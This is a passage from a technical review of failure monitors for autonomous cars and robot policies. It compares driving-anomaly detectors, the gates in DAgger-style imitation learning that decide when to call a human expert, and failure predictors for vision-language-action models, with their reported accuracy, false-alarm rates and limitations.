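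The test set contained 349 failures. About a third came from bad weather and light, and the rest came from driving networks with deliberate faults, which the team took from a collection and ran in sunshine. ThirdEye's frame-to-frame score caught 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle caught 75%. On the faulty networks alone, ThirdEye caught all of the failures that far ahead and SelfOracle caught 54%. At the simulator's speed of 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

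That lead did not appear in a second comparison. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested both monitors again, along with ensembles of driving networks, on simulations from the same benchmarks. The results below are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
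|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | Over 100 times as long as an ensemble |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

ThirdEye still caught more failures than SelfOracle, but it raised so many false alarms that it scored lower on a combined measure that gives heavy weight to caught failures (66 out of 100, against 75). In the 2022 paper, ThirdEye had led by 85 to 57. Grewal and colleagues used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle and measured the warning periods differently, and either change could have affected the ranking. They also reported each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best in the tests. This overstates how well all the monitors would work in a real car, because nobody setting one up would know that threshold beforehand.

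The driving network here takes up only about 4.7 megabytes, so running an ensemble of five copies took less time than running one autoencoder. Ensembles slowed down a large robot policy considerably, and with a policy of several gigabytes, an ensemble could easily be slower than an autoencoder.

In all these driving studies, the monitors scored recordings, and nothing took control when an alarm went off. The studies therefore measure how well a score predicts trouble, not whether a handover would have prevented it.

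### A test car in a parking lot

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a system whose alarms trigger a response, and they tested parts of it on a Volkswagen ID.3. The system has two monitors. The function monitor compares the objects that different learned perception systems detect, but only within a safe zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related methods to detect scenes unlike the training data.

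The planned response depends on the alarm. If one perception system's output conflicts with the majority's, the car stops using that output. If the whole scene is unfamiliar, the car switches from learned perception to a rule-based system that groups points from a laser scanner and classifies them by size and shape. The car can then continue under restrictions or make an emergency stop. Either alarm also starts a recording for later training, and a remote operator can step in when the car cannot resolve the problem.

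The team staged one scene for each monitor in a parking lot in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. For the function monitor, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera-based system classified it as a truck, while the laser-based system found no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the conflict and triggered an emergency stop. Two perception systems cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the test did not show whether the car can identify the faulty one and keep driving.

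To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The training data included pedestrians but none lying on the ground, and the monitor flagged the scene and triggered an emergency stop. The team then retrained the perception network with the recording and repeated the scene. This time the network recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor neither flagged the scene nor triggered a stop, which left the ordinary driving system to stop for the person. Because the repeat used the scene that had just been added to the training data, it does not show how the car would respond to a person lying in another position or on another road.

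Aslam and colleagues call this an initial, qualitative evaluation. They tested each monitor on its own and did not test the switch to rule-based perception. They report no false-alarm or miss rates, and plan to measure the complete system on public roads.

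## How does a robot in training decide when to call its teacher?

The Volkswagen team once retrained a network on a scene that had set off an alarm. Interactive imitation learning does this kind of retraining routinely. A robot acts, an expert corrects it, and the corrections become new training data. The gate should hand over control before the robot fails, and it also determines which situations the policy learns from next. The main drawback is the amount of expert time required, and much of the research tries to request help less often without losing the important corrections.

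### Why imitation drifts

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only to copy recordings of an expert. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge. After a small error, the car is in a position the recordings barely cover, so another error is more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how fast such errors can grow. If a policy errs at a rate of ε per step in the situations the expert visits, its expected number of errors over a task of T steps can be as high as T²ε, because the first error can come at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if the policy recovered from every error immediately.

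Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy on the situations it gets into itself:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every one of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the policies themselves visited, and u is the most that one error can add to that loss if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert can recover from any error within a few steps, u is small and this bound grows with T instead of T². If one error can ruin the rest of the task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be close to T and the guarantee is no better than for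 behavioural cloning.

Step 3 is easy when the expert is a computer program, but a person cannot label every state for long. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why people also label states badly. A driver steers by watching how the car responds. In one version of DAgger, the policy drives and the car ignores the person's steering. In another, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whose command the car obeys, which can feel to the person like a lag in the controls. The person may start to steer differently, and the policy then learns from those distorted commands.

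### Leaving the decision to a person

In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the expert watches the policy and takes over when they see danger. The expert then steers back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between stationary vehicles, in simulation and with a real car on a road with simulated obstacles. The driver of the real car took over by turning a second steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. In simulation, all policies started from the same 10,000 labelled examples and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Policies trained with HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily to avoid collisions and stay on the road than those trained with DAgger, whose results became unstable in the later rounds.

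For HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues also trained the policy as an ensemble and recorded how much its members disagreed each time the driver took over. They averaged the last quarter of these readings to set a threshold for judging where the finished policy was reliable. The driver decided when to take over, so HG-DAgger can run without an ensemble. But someone has to watch the robot all the time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks where people cannot spot danger and react quickly. In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to call the expert, who can do something else in the meantime.

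### SafeDAgger step by step

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built such a gate for a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their method, SafeDAgger, starts by measuring how far the policy departs from the expert:

deviation = (policy's steering angle − expert's steering angle)²

Steering angles run from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 0.0025, so a situation counts as unsafe if the two angles differ by more than 0.05. About 22% of the first training examples were unsafe by this definition.

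While the policy is driving, the expert's angle is unknown. A second, much smaller network therefore predicts whether the deviation is above the threshold. Its input is the set of features from the policy's last image-processing layer, so it needs no ensemble. It outputs p, the probability that the situation is safe, and learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

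Here y is 1 for a safe situation and 0 for an unsafe one. If the situation is safe, an output p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a p of 0.1 gives 2.303, so confident mistakes give the largest losses. In this report's terms, 1 − p is a failure score.

Each round then has four steps:

1. The car drives around the training tracks. The expert has control whenever the classifier flags the situation as unsafe.
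2. The software keeps only the flagged situations and labels them with the expert's actions.
3. The policy trains on the old and new examples together.
4. The classifier trains again, because the new policy makes different mistakes.

Zhang and Cho used seven tracks for training and three for testing. Even the first policy, trained only on recordings, drove the test tracks without fault when the gate could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly on its own. A policy trained with ordinary DAgger improved more slowly, although it received the same number of new examples, picked at random from up to 390,000 in each round.

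The expert in these tests was a program that had access to the exact positions of the other cars and could take over instantly, but a person would need warning. Zhang and Cho report a similar trend when the classifier predicted the deviation one second ahead, and one second may be enough warning for an attentive driver.

Keeping only the flagged situations also means that the classifier's misses go uncorrected. If it fails to flag an unsafe situation, nobody labels that situation, so neither the policy nor the classifier receives a correction. False alarms can be corrected, because the expert's action shows that the policy was right and the next classifier can learn from that.

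### Fewer, longer interventions

SafeDAgger tends to switch back and forth, because its classifier often returns control to the policy too early. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure what this costs the expert:

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions)

L is the time one switch takes, measured in units of one action. Suppose the expert has to walk over to the robot and L is 10. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and take as much time as 220 actions. Two interventions of ten actions each involve four switches and take as much time as 60 actions, although the expert performs 20 actions in both cases.

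LazyDAgger uses SafeDAgger's classifier to decide when to call the expert, but not when to end an intervention. Once the expert is in control, LazyDAgger compares their actual actions with the ones the policy proposes, and returns control to the robot only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. It also adds random noise to the expert's actions, so that the robot visits more nearby states and the expert demonstrates how to recover from them.

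On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger switched 60% less often than SafeDAgger on average and performed as well as DAgger with 88% fewer expert actions. On a real robot that handled fabric, it also switched 60% less often, and its success rate was 60% higher. In a simulated fabric-smoothing task, however, LazyDAgger needed more expert actions than SafeDAgger. It therefore saves effort only where switching is so slow that fewer switches make up for the longer interventions.

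### Novelty, risk and a budget

A large deviation from the expert is not always dangerous. A robot arm can move through empty space along many paths, but a small error matters when it is closing its gripper on an object. People may also act differently in the same situation on two occasions.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses disagreement within an ensemble as a second signal. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the policy keeps control only if the ensemble's average action is close to the expert's and the spread of its members' actions is small. This comparison requires the expert to supply an action at every step, which is the burden that robot-gated methods are supposed to remove. An earlier version, *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), gets a range of actions from one network by dropout, which switches off random parts of it.

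*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) also uses an ensemble to measure novelty, but it doesn't need the expert's action while the robot is in control. It adds a risk score for situations that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. A separate network estimates the chance that the policy will reach its goal from the current state, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. The robot calls for help if either score is above its threshold. It takes control back when the risk is low and its proposed action is close to what the expert is doing.

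The estimate gives less weight to success further in the future, so the risk score partly measures distance from the goal. If each step reduced the value by 1%, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps would have a risk score of 0.63.

The user chooses how often the robot may ask for help, and the software sets the thresholds to match. For a limit of 1%, it sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from states the robot has already visited. Two scores with a 1% limit each can produce requests in nearly 2% of steps, as they did in the ring task, where novelty triggered a switch in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

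The counts in the table below are averages over successful training runs. The success rates are for the finished policies, first acting alone and then with the expert available.

| Method | Interventions per run | Expert actions per run | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | none | none | 24% | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% | 55% |
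| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% | 100% |

Removing either the novelty score or the risk score cut the success rate of ThriftyDAgger's policy acting alone from 73% to 49%, so both scores contributed. But the policy also learned from about twice as many expert actions per run as HG-DAgger's, and some of its lead over HG-DAgger may come from the extra data. SafeDAgger's results show that a gate can rescue a policy without helping to train it. Its policy succeeded 24% of the time alone, no better than behavioural cloning, and 85% of the time with help.

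Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the people found 33 pairs of cards. LazyDAgger was the next best of the robot-gated methods, with 5.1 tasks and 20.9 pairs. With HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots and so did not play the game, yet the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks. Watching three robots seems to have been harder than answering their requests.

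The result was less clear on a real surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs using camera images. The policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger and in 10 of 15 after training with HG-DAgger.

### Doing without the ensemble

Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, replace the ensemble with a novelty score from a single trained network. Their method, RND-DAgger, starts with a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's outputs for the states in the training data:

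score = ‖random network's output − predicted output‖²

The random network's outputs have no meaning, so the second network can predict them only in states similar to those it trained on, and its error tends to be large elsewhere. Biré and colleagues set the threshold at twice the average error on the training data. The expert keeps control until the error has stayed below that threshold for a fixed number of steps.

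On a simulated racing track, RND-DAgger switched control 368 times, compared with 2,785 for EnsembleDAgger and 3,437 for a version of LazyDAgger. All three policies completed about 94% or 95% of their laps. In a maze, RND-DAgger's policy reached the goal 72% of the time, compared with 63% and 58% for the others. In a running task, LazyDAgger switched less than half as often as RND-DAgger. The experts in all three tests were programs. When a person taught the racing policy, RND-DAgger did about as well as HG-DAgger with a similar number of demonstrations. It took much less of the person's time, partly because the simulation could run at high speed between requests.

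These policies received positions, speeds and distances instead of camera images. Biré and colleagues warn that images could cause false alarms, since a screen showing random pictures would look new every time. The method also assumes that the expert can take over immediately.

Diff-DAgger (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) needs no extra network. It works with a diffusion policy, a network trained to remove random noise that the software has added to an expert's movements. To act, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until a plan remains. Diff-DAgger then adds noise to that plan in 512 different ways, and the score is the network's average error in undoing it. The score should be low if the situation and the plan resemble the training data. The robot calls its teacher when the score exceeds a threshold, usually the 99th percentile of the scores on the training data. In most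 of the tasks, this has to happen twice in a row.

This avoids a problem that ensembles have when there is more than one good way to do a task. Suppose four networks have learned to pass an obstacle on either side. Two propose steering at −0.3 and two at +0.3. The spread is 0.3, which suggests high uncertainty even though both plans are good. With a single diffusion policy, either plan would score low because the training data contain both.

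Lee and colleagues tested how well each score predicted failure when the policy succeeded about half the time. On the hardest task, inserting a charger into a socket in simulation, Diff-DAgger's score caught 68% of the failures and raised false alarms in 18% of the successful runs. An ensemble caught 22% and raised false alarms in 73%, so it raised alarms more often in successful runs than in failed ones. All methods used the same percentile for their thresholds, which may have suited some scores better than others.

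A poor rule for calling the expert can be worse than no rule. After training on the same number of demonstrations, the charger policy succeeded in 84% of runs with Diff-DAgger, 49% with behavioural cloning, which has no such rule, 47% with ThriftyDAgger and 37% with EnsembleDAgger. Lee and colleagues suspect that the ensembles missed too many failures, so the robot had often strayed far from any useful state before the expert took over. On a simulated pushing task, one round of training took 0.54 hours with Diff-DAgger, 7.8 times faster than with an ensemble of five.

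### Learning when a person would step in

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes AIM, a method that tries to imitate the expert's decision to intervene as well as the expert's actions. AIM trains a network to output −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the policy's action if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. The network also learns to raise its score in the steps before such a disagreement, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. AIM doesn't need an ensemble, but the expert has to watch the first two runs.

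As the policy improves, fewer of its actions earn a +1, and Cai and colleagues report that requests for help decline. The threshold partly counteracts this decline because the software keeps resetting it to the 95th percentile of the current scores on states from the robot's own runs. About 5% of those states can therefore score above it, however good the policy has become.

In a driving simulator, AIM's policy reached its destination in 82% of test runs after the expert had spent 2,000 steps watching or driving, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. The expert succeeded in 84%. HG-DAgger's expert spent more than half of its steps only watching, so its policy received about 900 expert actions, compared with 1,900 for AIM's. The experts were all neural networks rather than people, so they did not tire or become inconsistent.

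TubeDAgger instead fixes the gate before training begins. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) run the expert many times and compute a "reach-tube", a region around the expert's usual path that changes with time. The expert takes over when the robot nears the edge of the tube or leaves it, and gives control back when the robot is well inside. The policy can act differently from the expert as long as it stays in familiar states.

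On a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, TubeDAgger needed an average of 84 switches before the policy could do the task alone, compared with 109 for EnsembleDAgger and 536 for LazyDAgger. But its final policy scored 9,135 points, lower than EnsembleDAgger's 10,790 and LazyDAgger's 10,197. Its score also depends heavily on its thresholds, although Lemmel and colleagues say these need no tuning for each task. In their own results, one pair of thresholds gave 7,338 points on HalfCheetah and another gave −340. The method also relies on how far into the task the robot is, so if a robot pauses for ten seconds and then carries on correctly, the gate will compare it with the wrong part of the tube.

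### Watching the task instead of the policy

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, argue that gates should not depend on the policy, because each round of training changes the policy and may make the old threshold unsuitable. Their gate relies on a separate model, Robometer-4B, which uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1.

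The gate calls the expert when progress suddenly drops, such as when an object slips from the gripper, or when it stalls, such as when the robot keeps missing its grasp. The gate computes the rank correlation between time and estimated progress over a short window and a long one. A correlation of 1 means steady progress, and −1 means steady decline. The short window triggers an alarm if the correlation is below −0.9 and estimated progress has dropped by at least 0.05. Estimates of 0.50, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40 would trigger it, because their correlation is −1 and the drop is 0.10. A steady slide from 0.500 to 0.496 also has a correlation of −1, but the drop is too small. The long window triggers an alarm if the correlation is below 0.

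Li and colleagues first tested detection on four simulated household tasks from the LIBERO set. They recorded 200 runs of each task, used 50 to train the rival monitors that needed training, and tested all the monitors on the other 150. The rivals included ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and two monitors designed for deployed robots, SAFE and logpZO. Reward-DAgger had the highest balanced accuracy on every task, at least 0.96.

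That figure describes a gate tuned for each task from 3,600 combinations of settings, while each rival method had 43 possible thresholds. Li and colleagues chose the settings on one part of the data and tested them on another, which limits the advantage of having more options but does not remove it. They also tested whether settings carry over to new tasks, which is more relevant to the claim that the gate needs no retuning. Settings tuned on one task were unreliable on others, with average losses of up to 7.7 percentage points. Settings tuned on four tasks together worked well on two new ones, losing 1.3 points on one and gaining 0.4 on the other.

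Accurate alarms also took time. The simulated robot had 40 seconds for each task, and the short and long windows cover 3.75 and 11.25 seconds. At a balanced accuracy of 0.95, the average alarm in a failed run came 12 to 18 seconds after the start. That delay is acceptable for a robot arm that keeps missing a cup, but a car could crash before the alarm came.

The team then trained a large vision-language-action model on four tasks with a real arm and human teachers, using the same settings as in simulation. The table shows how often the policy succeeded without help, before training and after two rounds.

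| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take a towel and screwdriver out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger averaged 64%, compared with 55% for Diff-DAgger and 53% for ThriftyDAgger. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 runs, so one run changes it by 5 points, and the differences on individual tasks could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also report that Reward-DAgger usually had the best return on human effort, which is the success rate with help divided by 1 plus the share of runs in which the expert intervenes. For the real arm, this success rate is partly hypothetical, because a run with an alarm counted as a success if a person judged that an expert could still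 have saved the task.

### Does a gate that ignores the policy need less upkeep?

The work needed after each policy update differs a great deal between methods.

| Method | Needs an ensemble | Work after each policy update |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger | No | Retrain the classifier |
| EnsembleDAgger | Yes | Retrain every member |
| ThriftyDAgger | Yes | Retrain every member and the risk network, reset thresholds |
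| RND-DAgger | No | Retrain the predicting network, reset the threshold |
| Diff-DAgger | No | Reset the threshold |
| AIM | No | Retrain the scoring network, reset thresholds |
| TubeDAgger | No | None |
| Reward-DAgger | No | None |

Much of this work is automatic. Diff-DAgger, for example, resets its threshold by computing scores on data it already has. The argument for a fixed gate is stronger when the alternative is a monitor such as SAFE or logpZO, which needs new runs of the latest policy. In simulation, Li and colleagues gave these monitors 50 extra runs after every round. They left the monitors out of the real-robot tests because calibration was highly unstable with only 20 runs.

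A fixed gate depends on the reward model. When Li and colleagues replaced Robometer with another model, RynnValue-4B, and kept the same settings, the real arm's success rate after two rounds was 70% instead of 80% on the block task and 25% instead of 40% on the marker task. Each rate comes from only 20 runs, so this is weak evidence that a new reward model may need new settings. Robometer also had an advantage on three of the four real tasks, because its training data included the same tasks or similar ones. Only the basket task was new to it. The policy improved on that task too, which is encouraging, but one task is little evidence of how the model would judge progress in an unfamiliar factory or kitchen.

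Errors in the progress estimate can trigger needless calls to the expert or prevent necessary ones. If a robot has to put down one object before it can reach another, the estimate may fall even though the robot is doing the right thing. If the robot confidently places the wrong object in the bowl, the estimate may keep rising. Li and colleagues point out that such errors affect only when the robot asks for help, because the policy learns from the expert's corrections and not from the estimates. A bad estimate therefore cannot directly teach the robot a wrong movement.

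A reward model that scores a certain failure as progress will do so in every round, because training doesn't update it. The expert then never demonstrates how to recover, and the policy may go on failing in the same way. SafeDAgger has a similar problem, because the failures its gate misses go unlabelled. ThriftyDAgger's risk network also trains on the robot's own runs, so it can learn from failures that nobody interrupted. In Diff-DAgger, the expert takes over if time runs out before the robot has finished the task or asked for help. This simpler safeguard would work with any of these gates.

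## Can a deployed robot policy's own signals predict that it will fail?

The gates used in training can learn from a teacher's corrections, but a deployed robot's monitor has only recordings of earlier runs and whatever the policy computes as it acts. Researchers have built monitors that use the policy's features, how unusual the current observation is, whether the policy's plans agree with one another, or where the next plan is likely to lead. All of these are research systems, tested mostly on robot arms.

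### A classifier on the policy's features

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted the features of π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model, as it attempted ten simulated household tasks. The features of failing runs drifted into the same region, whatever the task. A small network trained to recognise failure on some tasks might therefore detect it on others.

SAFE takes the features from the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into movements, and combines them into one vector e for each step. The simpler of its two versions passes each vector through a small network g, squashes the output to between 0 and 1 with a function σ, and adds up the results:

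s(t) = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

If each of the first 20 steps contributes 0.05 and each of the next five contributes 0.9, the failure score climbs slowly to 1 and then quickly to 5.5. This sum also rises in a successful run, so the threshold has to change with time. The other version outputs a number between 0 and 1 using an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

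Training SAFE requires both successful and failed runs, but a person only has to label each run as a whole. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step.

In simulated tests of this kind, the simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue until time is up, so a monitor that only counted steps would appear to predict failure perfectly. Gu and colleagues prevented this by judging all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

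Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the two versions of SAFE had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks they were trained on. A score based only on distance to stored features also reached 0.81. On new tasks, SAFE reached 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the best distance score and 0.67 for the Mahalanobis distance.

The results were much weaker on a real arm. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and no monitor had an AUROC above 0.64 on tasks it had not trained on. They suspect the real tasks were too varied for the failures to share a pattern. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed by making unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view, which may be why its failures were so easy to group.

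### Finding the failure within a run

Whole-run labels are crude. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same labels but do not apply them to every step. Their training has two rules:

- The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin.
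- Within a failed run, the average score after the sharpest jump must exceed the average before it by another margin.

Suppose a failed run has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The sharpest jump comes at the fourth step, and it can be found from the scores without anyone marking when the failure began. The scores average 0.13 before that step and 0.85 from then on. The difference of 0.72 exceeds a margin of 0.5, so the second rule adds no penalty.

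On new simulated tasks, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 83% with the policy OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the better version of SAFE. On a real robot arm, it reached 91% on new tasks with cubes and 97% on new kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88%. When Park and colleagues went back to labelling every step and changed nothing else, balanced accuracy in simulation fell by about 19 points, so most of the gain seems to come from how the method treats the labels.

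An accurate alarm can still come too late. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that features recorded after a failure teach a network to recognize runs that have already failed, when it needs to recognize runs that are about to fail. Hide-and-Seek's second rule uses those later features. Podolinsky and colleagues train their monitor, VLA-Tug, only on the part of each failed run before the failure. This requires a label for when the failure began, which they had the AI model Gemini produce from video for about one cent per failed run.

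An alarm counts only if it comes no later than that moment. The measure is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20%.

| New tasks | VLA-Tug | SAFE (LSTM version) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with familiar skills | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| Simulated, with a skill absent from training | 39% | 30% | 16% |
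| Real robot | 26% | 25% | 20% |

VLA-Tug's lead is clearest where the new tasks differ most from the old ones. On the real robot, none of the three did much better than chance.

VLA-Tug also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress. A fallback could use the type to choose between trying again and stopping. Podolinsky and colleagues compared VLA-Tug's accuracy, averaged over the types, with that of always naming the most common type. VLA-Tug was up to 79% better on new simulated tasks and 8% better on a new real one. If all ten types occur, always naming one gives an average accuracy of only 10%, and a 79% improvement raises that to about 18%, which is too low to choose the fallback by the predicted type alone.

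### What the features encode

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tried to find out what such classifiers detect. They recorded OpenVLA's activations, the numbers inside the network, over 500 simulated runs. They then used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into lists of 2,048 entries, only 64 of which are active at a time. Each entry is more likely than an original activation to correspond to something a person can recognise.

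One entry was a strong sign of failure. Of the 30 runs in which it was most active, 29 failed, and they came from four different tasks. In those runs the arm had almost stopped moving next to the object it was meant to handle. Another entry was most active when the robot was carrying an object to a basket, and 28 of its top 30 runs succeeded. Both entries seem to reflect what the robot is already doing, so using them is closer to early detection than to forecasting.

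Rogers and colleagues also asked whether the warning comes while the task can still succeed. They restored saved simulation states, let the policy continue from each one several times, and located the point after which it almost never succeeded. Before that point, a simple classifier on the sparse entries had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). The table shows what this means for a gate in runs of up to 520 steps.

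| Threshold on predicted chance of failure | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged while the task could be saved | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

None of these settings would work well in practice. Even the middle one interrupts a quarter of the good runs and misses nearly half of the preventable failures. The classifier may also get some of its accuracy from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs on one task and 12% on another, so knowing the task alone would help predict the outcome.

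### Learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue that failures are too varied to collect. One policy, whose only task was to put a square on a peg, failed by dropping the square early or late, placing it at various tilts, or never picking it up. A monitor trained on some of these failures might miss the others. Their system, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs and treats a departure from them as a sign of failure.

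Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and did best with a new one, logpZO. Like Wellhausen and colleagues' terrain monitor, it uses a normalizing flow, which here learns from observations in successful runs. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of the flow's bell-shaped distribution, and the score is the squared distance from that centre:

score = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Here z is the converted observation and d is how many numbers it contains. When d is 2, familiar observations score 2 on average. An observation converted to (0.5, −1) scores 1.25, and one converted to (3, −4) scores 25. The same network could in principle give the probability of the original observation, but that calculation includes a term that is hard to estimate when the observation contains many numbers.

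logpZO is a novelty score and shares the usual weakness. In one of the team's tests, a robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, with a spatula beside it, neither of which was in the training data. The robot usually failed but sometimes managed it, and an alarm in those runs would be false.

New tasks cause the same problem on a larger scale. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the AUROC of logpZO fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones. Random network distillation, the score used in RND-DAgger, fell from 0.75 to 0.66.

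logpZO can also miss mistakes in familiar scenes, such as a robot calmly picking up the wrong tin.

### Plans that disagree

A policy that plans 50 movements may carry out only 25 before it plans again, so the second half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one. A monitor can compare these two halves.

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, relies on this overlap. Its consistency score, STAC, is the one that caught 99% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes. A generative policy can produce a different plan each time it runs on the same observation, so STAC draws many plans at every step (256 in the original design) and measures the statistical distance between the new set and the previous one where they overlap. STAC needs no failed runs, but it misses robots that fail by steadily doing the wrong thing, so Sentinel adds a vision-language model that checks the camera images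 for progress on the task. Such models are slow. One that Park and colleagues tested took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while their own monitor took a thousandth of a second.

FIPER, the monitor designed by Römer and colleagues, also draws many plans but compares those drawn at the same moment. It measures their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter. In the earlier example of an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side, if four of eight plans steer at −0.3 and four at +0.3, they form two groups and the entropy is 1 bit. If the eight are spaced evenly between −0.3 and +0.3, each is its own group and the entropy is 3 bits. The spread would again be misleading, because it is higher for the two sensible groups (0.3) than for the scattered plans (about 0.2), some of which head straight for the obstacle.

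FIPER's second score is random network distillation, applied to the policy's own features. Both scores learn what is normal from successful runs.

Sampling many plans from a large policy takes a lot of computation. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead compares only the robot's current plan with the previous one. It divides the difference between them by how far the hand is due to move over the period being compared. A difference of 2 centimetres counts as 0.1 when the hand is due to move 20 centimetres, and as 1 when it is due to move only 2, as it might when fitting a part into a hole.

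VLA-FAIL also computes a Mahalanobis distance between the policy's features and those from its training data. These policies start each plan from random noise, which also affects the features, so Seligmann and colleagues compute the features from one fixed noise sample. Computing both scores added 1 to 3 milliseconds, or about 1% to 2%, to the time taken for each plan.

### Both scores or either one

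FIPER raises an alarm only if both its scores are high, while VLA-FAIL raises one if either is. Suppose each score catches 80% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, and that the two are independent. Requiring both then catches 64% of failures with false alarms in 1% of successful runs, while accepting either catches 96% with false alarms in 19%. Real scores are rarely independent, so the actual differences are smaller. Römer and colleagues required both in FIPER because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its plans may scatter briefly during a successful run.

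The looser rule helps when the scores detect different failures. Seligmann and colleagues found that inconsistent plans were the better sign of failure on tasks where the robot made jerky movements. The feature distance was better when the robot kept repeating a failed action, and it tended to give earlier warnings.

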